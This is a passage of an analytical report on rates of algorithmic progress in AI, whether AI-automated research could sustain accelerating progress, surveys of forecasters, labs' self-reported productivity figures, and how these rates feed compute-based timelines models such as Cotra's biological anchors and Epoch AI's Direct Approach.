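Lifland's estimate of 6.3-fold a year started from a rough overall figure of 4-fold. Most studies of text prediction and general benchmarks gave about 2.5- to 3.5-fold, results in mathematics and coding seemed to exceed 10-fold, and comparisons within Alibaba's Qwen family gave about 4-fold. He then raised the overall figure by a third on a logarithmic scale, from 4 to 4^(4/3) ≈ 6.3, to allow for methods whose benefits grow with compute. He was very unsure how large this adjustment should be. The adjustment also makes a figure for software depend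 partly on compute growth, so it should shrink if that growth slows.

Lifland expected human-driven progress to slow from 2028. He guessed that the number of researchers at leading companies, adjusted for quality, was growing by 50 per cent a year. He thought limits on investment would reduce that growth to 10 per cent over a few years. He also expected compute growth to fall from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. AI systems that do research might offset some of the loss.

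In the production model, if staff were the only input, 6.3-fold progress a year with 50 per cent staff growth would require an r of about 4.5, well above any central estimate in the table. If staff growth then fell to 10 per cent, long-run progress would be 1.5-fold a year. If experimental computing is also an input, with a weight of two-thirds, and grows in line with training compute, r is about 1.6 and long-run progress falls to about 1.7-fold. So even a forecaster who starts from a fast rate will predict a large slowdown if they assume that inputs grow more slowly.

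Staff numbers showed little sign of this by 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites growth of 2.3-fold a year in OpenAI's staff and about 2.4-fold in headcount across AI laboratories since late 2022. Both rates are much higher than Lifland's 50 per cent, partly because Lifland tried to exclude people hired for products and sales and to adjust for quality. If researchers are a shrinking share of staff, research input has grown more slowly than headcount and r is higher than 1.07.

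Headcount cannot keep growing 2.4-fold a year for long. A company with 2,000 employees would have about 160,000 after five years and almost 13 million after ten. Human research will therefore probably reach its limit within a few years, though this could happen sooner if investors are unwilling to pay for more staff.

Computing power for research has also grown fast. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending and found that its computing for research and training grew at a nearly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, almost as fast as METR's time horizons, which implies growth of more than 3-fold a year. OpenAI projects a similar pace until about 2028 and slower growth after that. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecasts a slowdown by around 2029 because of limits on investment or chip factory capacity. AI chips already took up perhaps 15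 per cent of that capacity, which leaves fewer than three doublings before manufacturers need to build more factories. Better chip designs would still add some computing power.

Redwood Research expects AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does. Given the dates above, a noticeable slowdown would come around 2030 or a little later, so a forecast for the end of 2030 is unusually sensitive to small errors in timing.

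### How far progress could go

The production model puts no ceiling on efficiency, which keeps growing as long as research input grows. In reality, training a system to a given level must take some minimum amount of computation, however much research is done.

Mathematicians know the minimum amount of computation needed for a few problems. Any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs about n × log₂(n) comparisons in the worst case, or roughly 20 million for a million items, and ordinary methods already come close. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for training a neural network to a useful level of performance. The limit of about ten pictures per category for AlexNet's target came only from a rough check on one network.

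For language models, researchers have estimated a minimum error but not a minimum amount of compute. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess the next word wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* sets this unavoidable error at 1.9 on its scale, and a study using other text datasets found values from 1.68 to 2.01. The minimum error limits how well a model can predict text, but a better method might still reach the same accuracy with far less compute.

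People learn from much less text than language models do. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 220 million, whereas the largest models may train on 100 trillion or more, several hundred thousand times as many. This gap suggests a lot of room for better methods, but it does not show how much compute they would save, because the brain may do far more computation per word and starts with a structure shaped by evolution. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead.

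A shortage of good data could stop progress from better data selection much earlier. Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can improve them only to a limited extent. Synthetic text may extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concluded that a data shortage would probably slow accelerating progress but not stop it.

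Rapid progress could not last long even if the limit on algorithmic efficiency were very distant. If the best possible methods needed a thousandth of today's compute, progress at 0.5 OOM a year would reach the limit in six years. If they needed a millionth, it would take twelve. If research inputs grew slowly and progress fell to 1.1-fold a year, the first thousandfold gain alone would take almost 70 years. A slowdown in research inputs would therefore affect forecasts for the coming decades long before the limit did.

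## Whether AI research done by AI could keep the rate up

Limits on hiring and investment slow research only while people do most of it. If AI systems take over research work, more efficient AI adds research labour, which can then make AI more efficient still. This feedback is the main reason to think that fast progress could continue after staff numbers stop growing.

### The feedback condition

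Suppose AI systems do all the research at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. If a better method halves the computation needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Research input R is then proportional to efficiency A, and the growth equation becomes

g = constant × A^(λ − β)

Because r = λ/β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. With an r of 1.5, doubling the total research done so far lets the same compute run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. With an r of 0.5, the same compute runs only 1.4 times as many, and the next doubling takes longer.

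The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if λ were 1 and the first doubling took nine months, the pace of 2.5-fold growth a year. The values of r other than 1 are estimates given earlier, including the low end of the range for AI models.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 21 months | 22 years | About 1,500 years |
| 0.83 | 10 months | 16 months | 32 months |
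| 1 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1.07 | 8.6 months | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| 1.89 | 6.5 months | 2.4 months | 2 weeks |

Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 17 years if r is 1.07 and after less than three years if r is 1.89. Progress would reach some limit before then, so only the early doublings mean much.

Fully automating research is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that diminishing returns could prevent it. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

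The argument also depends on models becoming cheaper to run, not just cheaper to train, because lower running costs are what let a laboratory use more AI researchers. As with the two Qwen models compared earlier, a newer model can be cheaper to train but more expensive to run. A laboratory that progressed in this way would have better but fewer AI researchers.

### Keeping the rate up without an explosion

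Efficiency could keep growing at its recent rate even if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself. Suppose research input combines staff L with AI labour, which is the number of chips running AI researchers, K, times their efficiency:

R = L^(1 − s) × (K × A)^s

Here s is the weight of AI labour in research. If staff grow at rate n and chips at rate c, long-run growth in efficiency is

g = r × [(1 − s) × n + s × c] / (1 − r × s)

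The next table assumes an r of 1.07 and staff growth of only 10 per cent a year. The middle column uses the 1.55-fold growth in compute that Eli Lifland expected by 2031. The last column uses the recent 3.3-fold growth in the world's AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Weight of AI labour (s) | Chips fixed | Chips grow 1.55-fold a year | Chips grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
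| 0 | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 0.25 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.1× | 1.8× | 4.4× |

If the number of chips is fixed, moving half the research to AI hardly changes the result, because most of the benefit comes from having more chips to run AI researchers on. With 1.55-fold growth in chips, AI labour would need a weight of about 0.6 to keep efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, which is a large share but well short of full automation.

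A laboratory can also give AI researchers a larger share of its existing chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a shift can raise K very quickly for a while, but it has to stop when other uses of compute become more valuable.

### When experiments are the scarce input

The formula for g stops working when r × s reaches 1, because at that point the feedback sustains itself. Reaching that point is much harder if research also needs something that AI labour cannot supply. The most likely such input is experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly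 produce a released model.

In one calculation, Ho and Whitfill give experimental compute a weight of two-thirds, which leaves at most one-third for AI labour. With the number of chips fixed, r would then have to exceed 3. When they count both inputs, they get an r of just under 1.

Even this calculation assumes that a laboratory can always make up for missing experiments with more thinking. If it can't, its computing power can limit how fast research goes. If a laboratory's chips can test ten ideas a week, and no idea is useful until it has been tested, a million more AI researchers could speed up the work only by choosing better ideas to test or by designing tests that need less computing power.

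Better methods might also relax the limit. If an experiment consists of training a model to a fixed level, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. In that case both inputs grow with efficiency, and the condition returns to r > 1. But if researchers learn something useful only from experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, experiments still need as much compute as before.

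Nobody has good evidence on which case is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer from price changes how easily laboratories substitute staff for experimental compute, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest simply asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### What 18 forecasters expected in August 2025

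METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters about this feedback in a pilot study published in August 2025. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a field relevant to AI, and three more had done research in machine learning.

In the main question, participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

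The question describes a very large acceleration. If effective compute had grown 10-fold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the six-year gain would be a million-fold. Matching it in two years would take growth of 1,000-fold a year. With training compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 220-fold a year. Someone who expected AI research to offset diminishing returns just enough to keep progress at its old pace should have answered close to zero. The low medians therefore don't show that the panel expected progress to slow down.

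METR also asked separately about physical compute, training algorithms and post-training. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much and post-training was the most likely to speed up. This fits the feedback argument, because AI researchers can work on post-training without waiting for new chip factories.

Participants then said how their answers would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median would be 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' 18 per cent. METR concludes that this milestone would settle most of the disagreement between the groups, but nearly all the change comes from the superforecasters. The experts' median rises by half a point, so as a group they either expected the milestone anyway or doubted that it would make much difference.

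A high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research engineering tasks, would have changed few participants' minds. Many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. One objected that developers would end up training for a fixed set of tasks, perhaps unintentionally. Another thought the benchmark didn't test novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research.

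The groups also disagreed about what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the study's own experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Their forecasts also differed for four extreme consequences for society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18 per cent for all four, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. In their written reasons, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on this.

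With so few people, one or two different answers could move either median noticeably. METR calls some of its summary figures fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and it saw signs that participants had understood the concepts differently. There is also no agreed way to check the forecast, because the question relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge whether two models have equal economic value.

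Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration was, according to CSET's report *When AI Builds AI*. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

A later panel expected a more gradual change in how many people AI companies need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that leading AI companies' value per employee would rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7 per cent a year. This is only indirect evidence about staffing, since a company's value also depends on interest rates and investors' hopes, but the forecast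 does not seem to imply that AI will soon replace most of these companies' staff.

### The laboratories' own measurements

By 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much their models helped with research. All the figures in this table are self-reported, and none measures how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing.

| What the company measured | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
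| Anthropic: productivity gain from using Claude | About 4-fold | Staff's assessment of their own work |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Company's count |
| Anthropic: how often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 64 per cent in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025 | Company's comparison |
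| Anthropic: share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | 26 per cent in August 2026, against under 1 per cent in February | Ratings made with Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI: share of research compute used to run coding models internally | 100-fold growth in six months | Company's count |

An engineer who merges eight times as much code does less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job and some of the extra code may have little value. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the 8-fold figure implies that coding agents make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

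Anthropic's 26 per cent comes from a catalogue of 378 kinds of task, each weighted by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic has published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings of individual tasks. The 26 per cent is also different from the weight s used above. Claude might lead a quarter of the work and still do little to speed up discovery if the tasks it leads are easy and the remaining work is the bottleneck.

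Independent reviewers have only limited access to better evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public material, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

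Surveys outside the laboratories also show gains, but smaller ones. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The workers estimated 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated.

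Self-reports probably overstate the gain from AI, but controlled trials may now understate it. In February 2026 METR reported that its follow-up trial was probably missing the most active users of AI, mainly because developers had come to expect larger benefits from it. METR also paid participants $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original study, which probably made the problem worse.

### Whether the feedback was strong enough in 2026

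Cunningham and colleagues turned the condition into a test that a laboratory could apply to each new model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. For self-sustaining acceleration, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

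Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research, at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both tripled every year. The index rises about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The condition is therefore met if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

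The best available comparison falls short of that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI has since made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, each point multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9 per cent. If it has made them twice as productive, the gain per point was about 4 per cent. Both figures are probably too high for research as a whole, since engineers' labour is only one of its inputs.

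However, the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value per point is rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their result also depends on the disputed rate of past progress. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r would be about 2.1 and the required gain would drop to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. But changing that number alone would be a mistake, because estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be high when extra compute appears to add little capability. In that case efficiency also adds fewer than 6.5 points, which raises the required gain again.

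Spending offers a second way to estimate the missing number. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much extra AI labour would add to its research. An older study of the trade-off between better models and more computation suggests that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old model. At 30 per cent, a laboratory would meet the condition only if it spent about half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and at 15 per cent it would have to spend the whole budget on them. No laboratory publishes this share, although it would be one of the most useful numbers for judging how strong the feedback is.

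Nobody has yet directly measured what a more capable model adds to research. METR piloted a way to do so in November 2026. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up the same training script. Earlier trials were hard to run because they asked people to work without AI, and comparing two models avoids this.

### More researchers or better ones

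The models above assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He argues that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

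Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which have to be done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. With fixed staff and compute, progress accelerates only if capability and efficiency each improve fast enough.

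The efficiency condition is the familiar one, r > 1, with the estimate of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. Among the 96 tasks that METR timed people on, long tasks are rare enough that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the work that still needs a person. The return on capability is

r_C = k × h × share / [(1 − σ) × growth of research input]

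where k, at 1.31, describes how quickly tasks thin out as they get longer, and h, at 1.93 a year, is the growth of the time horizon. The share of that growth due to software rather than compute is 0.46. The parameter σ, at 0.61, measures how easily one research task can stand in for another, and research input grows at 0.86 a year. The result is about 3.5, far above the required 1.

Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times.

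| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 per cent depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. The rate of efficiency growth also matters more than any other input. Both conditions hold in 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI research can sustain itself may therefore disagree mainly about how fast efficiency has already been growing.

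The capability estimate of 3.5 looks uncertain, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems and nobody knows whether the work inside an AI laboratory has the same mix of short and long tasks. If long projects make up more of real research than of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates less of that research. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration. On the other hand, the model may understate how much AI with better research judgement than any person would help, because it treats such AI as only more efficient at that task.

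These results are compatible with the lower ones of Cunningham and colleagues, because feedback that is too weak today can still be on course to become strong enough. Cunningham's team ask how much recent models have helped so far, and Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if the trends in efficiency and time horizons continued.

### Signs of acceleration and of diminishing returns

In an April 2026 Epoch AI report, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence that AI capabilities have been improving faster on three of four measures. They attribute the acceleration to reasoning models, which people developed, so faster progress is not by itself proof that research done by AI caused it.

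The most direct test of whether AI can improve algorithmic efficiency comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error in the least time. The training time to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up training per dollar. Contributors' estimates suggested that a 1 per cent speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they found almost nothing more.

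That pattern suggests agents soon use up the easy improvements and cannot yet find the harder ones. But the results come from a single run on a problem people had already worked on extensively, so they may understate what agents could do in a less explored area. A more capable model might also make further progress from the point where this one stopped.

If AI is better at some kinds of research than others, it might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Almost all further gains then have to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster,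 and less with new model designs.

A lack of training compute could have a similar effect. If most improvements pay off only in very large training runs, AI researchers on a fixed compute budget might discover methods they cannot use. But past research may show that pattern because compute was growing quickly, which gave researchers good reason to develop methods for large models. If compute growth stopped, people and AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work on a fixed budget.

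Even if better filtering of web text stops yielding gains, AI systems could go on designing new exercises for reinforcement learning.

Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, creating another feedback loop. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although outside investors still finance much of their spending. This loop is slower than the one through software and easier for outsiders to interrupt. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

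Whitfill and colleagues estimated what would happen if compute growth slowed, as OpenAI projects it will, and AI research did not become self-sustaining. In their model, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

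## What the forecasts imply in models of AI timelines

Several models use a rate of algorithmic progress to estimate a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2023 Hadshar put the XPT forecasts into two of these models. The superforecasters' inputs gave a median date of 2065 in one and about 2090 in the other, decades later than the dates from the models' default inputs. When asked directly, though, the superforecasters thought transformative AI much less likely than either model implied.

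### How a compute-based model produces a date

These models start with an estimate of the training compute that transformative AI would need with the methods of a base year. Each year developers can afford more compute, because they spend more and each dollar buys more, and better algorithms make that compute go further. The model's date is the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute requirement

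If all three factors grow at constant rates, the wait in years is the remaining gap in orders of magnitude (OOM) divided by the sum of the three growth rates in OOM per year. Suppose the gap is a factor of a million, or 6 OOM. The growth rates here are illustrative.

| Spending (OOM per year) | Hardware (OOM per year) | Algorithms (OOM per year) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 8.6 years |
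| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 12.2 years |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 11.1 years |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 18.2 years |

Slower algorithmic progress alone adds 3.7 years to the timeline and slower spending growth alone adds 2.5, but together they add 9.6. Each slowdown causes a longer delay when the other factors are also growing slowly, so there is no exact way to divide the combined delay between the two.

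Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the required compute by comparison with biology. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another is all the computation done over the course of evolution. The anchors are very far apart, so the model uses a wide probability distribution instead of a single figure. With Cotra's own inputs, it gave a 46 per cent chance that developers could afford enough compute by 2050.

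Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 bases its estimate on a scaling law instead of biology. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* explains it as a game in which a judge tries to tell a model's scientific writing from a scientist's. The judge needs more text as the model improves. If the judge still can't tell after reading about as much text as a scientific paper, Epoch AI assumes that the model can do scientific work. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to train such a model. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit, since a system might automate science without imitating scientists so closely.

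### XPT inputs in the Direct Approach

Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's figures for algorithmic progress and spending with the XPT forecasts but left the compute requirement unchanged, because the tournament had no question about it. The model draws its inputs at random, so the results are averages of five runs.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
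| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Current spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Hadshar attributes the largest part of the delay to slower growth in spending, and nearly as much to slower algorithmic progress. The starting level of spending hardly matters.

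A rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor, with a published median of about 0.66, to adjust for the difference between computer vision and transformative systems. At the middle of each range, the superforecasters' inputs reduce adjusted algorithmic progress from 0.28 to 0.10 OOM a year and spending growth from 0.21 to 0.04. Each change removes a little under 0.2 OOM a year, so the two are about equally important. This ignores the model's ceilings on algorithmic progress and spending.

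Epoch AI's model draws the rate of algorithmic progress from a bell curve. A curve fitted to the superforecasters' range of 0.09–0.20 OOM a year centres on 0.145, or one doubling every 2.1 years. But their median forecasts imply 0.19, or one every 1.6 years. The model therefore probably used a slower rate than they expected, and 2065 may be somewhat too late.

Hadshar's post also gives two different ranges for Epoch AI's own input, 0.21–0.65 in one table and 0.35–0.75 in another. According to Epoch AI's log of changes, the higher range came from a poll of its staff. On 31 July 2023, three weeks before Hadshar's post appeared, Epoch AI replaced it with the lower range, which it based on Erdil and Besiroglu's study of computer vision. Hadshar claims that neither XPT group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's, but this is true only of the old range. The experts' range slightly overlaps the new one,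 and the superforecasters' range ends just below it, at 0.20. The discrepancy could affect the default date of 2036, but not the dates of 2065 or 2052, because the runs that produced them replace Epoch AI's input.

Epoch AI also kept changing its model's defaults. It raised its estimates of both algorithmic progress and spending growth in October 2023, and the latest version of the model has a median of 2029. Epoch AI says these dates are extrapolations from trends, not its staff's overall views.

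### Why the same forecast looked fast beside Cotra's

The superforecasters' 1.6-year doubling time falls between Epoch AI's estimate and Cotra's. The middle of Epoch AI's range is equivalent to a doubling time of about eight months, while Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years.

Cotra started from faster figures. Hadshar quotes her as using two halving times from Hernandez and Brown's paper, 16 months for ImageNet and 13 months for mixed integer programming, and a summary of Grace's older findings, which ranged from 13 to 36 months. She lengthened these times because she expected slower progress towards general systems than on narrow benchmarks. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce the computation needed to train one only indirectly, through discoveries made on other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances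 in vision, language and movement before the total computation halved. Cotra wrote that the size of the adjustment was a judgement call and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her timelines model.

Hadshar estimates that Cotra's adjustment for narrow benchmarks lengthened the halving time about 1.7-fold, from 14 months to 24 at the fast end. Epoch AI's multiplier of 0.66, which serves the same purpose, lengthens it about 1.5-fold. Because these adjustments are similar, most of the difference between the two models' inputs comes from the measurements they started with. Cotra wrote before Erdil and Besiroglu produced their faster estimate.

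In the main analysis, Hadshar put the XPT forecast into Cotra's model without this adjustment. With the adjustment, the superforecasters' doubling time would be 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range. So they were not clearly more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms in general, because their forecast was about ImageNet, where she also expected faster progress.

Even without the adjustment, the superforecasters' inputs gave later dates than Cotra's. The next table shows why. For simplicity, it assumes constant growth from 2025 to 2050, whereas Cotra's full model lets growth in spending slow over time.

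| Factor | Cotra | Superforecasters | Effect on effective compute in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | $35 million | 1.5 OOM lower |
| Starting FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 OOM lower |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 2.1 OOM lower |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.2 OOM lower |
| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.9–2.6 OOM higher |

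Overall, effective compute in 2050 is about 3 to 4.5 OOM lower with the superforecasters' inputs than with Cotra's. Part of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. The XPT question on chip prices used retail prices, for example, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20 per cent chance of enough compute by 2050, 35 per cent by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. Their most aggressive inputs raise the 2050 figure to 32 per cent, and their most conservative inputs lower it to 7 per cent. Hadshar puts the median date at about 2090 in one post and about 2080 in another. The 2080 date doesn't fit the probabilities, since a straight line between 35 per cent in 2070 and 60 per cent in 2100 reaches 50 per cent in 2088. Hadshar also tried the 1.7-fold adjustment and found it made little difference to the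 results, although under constant growth it would remove almost two orders of magnitude by 2050.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that the model's premises had held up impressively but that its conclusion was twenty years too late. One likely cause is that the model assumed slow algorithmic progress. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for vision, it rises about 100-fold in five years. Under Cotra's halving times, it rises only 3- to 6-fold in the same period.

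Later models calculate the rate of algorithmic progress instead of taking it as a fixed input. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE do this from research inputs, including the work that AI takes over. To use such a model, a forecaster would have to estimate the returns to research rather than enter 0.19 OOM a year.

### Implied and stated probabilities

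After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants directly about AI by 2070. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75 per cent chance. With superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives 35 per cent and the Direct Approach 53 per cent, or 9 and 14 times as much. The experts said 16 per cent, against 65 per cent from the Direct Approach. (One sentence in Hadshar's post on the Direct Approach gives its results as 35 and 46 per cent, but the tables and a separate run on a subset of forecasters support 53 and 65.)

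Some of the gap arises because the survey and the two models forecast different events. The survey defined transformative AI as world output in some year exceeding its previous annual peak by more than 15 per cent. At that pace the world economy would double in five years. The two models estimate when developers could afford to train a system capable of transforming the economy. That could happen long before growth exceeded 15 per cent, and growth might never exceed it.

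In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13 per cent chance by 2070 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The growth requirement may therefore explain the drop from 13 to 3.75 per cent, but not why 13 per cent is so far below 35 or 53 per cent.

Superforecasters may also have rejected the models. If they accepted a 35 to 53 per cent chance of enough compute by 2070 and thought AGI impossible without it, their 13 per cent chance of AGI would mean they expected AGI in only about 25 to 37 per cent of cases where compute was sufficient. Cotra thought her model's output was a fair guide to the arrival of transformative AI 10 to 50 years ahead, with delays in deployment roughly offset by the chance of finding an entirely different route. A superforecaster could reasonably have expected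 more delays and a lower chance of another route.

They may also have thought the compute requirement was too low. Some XPT teams argued that scaling laws might fail, in which case AI would need new breakthroughs. In *Biological Anchors external review*, Lin also questions whether the architectures of 2022 could scale up to AGI. The blog Cold Takes, which is broadly sympathetic to Cotra's approach, concedes that the approach assumes developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. The Direct Approach's compute requirement may also be too low. When Convergence Analysis changed the model's assumptions about how much text a judge needs, within limits that seemed plausible, the median date moved decades later.

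The remaining explanation is inconsistent judgement, and the survey contains clear examples of it. About 26 per cent of superforecasters thought AGI had at least a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38 per cent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, that is, by 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36 and 61 per cent. The two extra years can hardly explain differences this large.

The growth forecasts contain a stricter contradiction. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15 per cent was 3.75 per cent by 2070 but only 3 per cent by 2100, and the experts' medians were 16 and 10 per cent. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. The matching numbers of respondents suggest that the same people answered both questions. If they did, some of them must have given 2100 a lower probability than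 2070, because otherwise the median could not have fallen.

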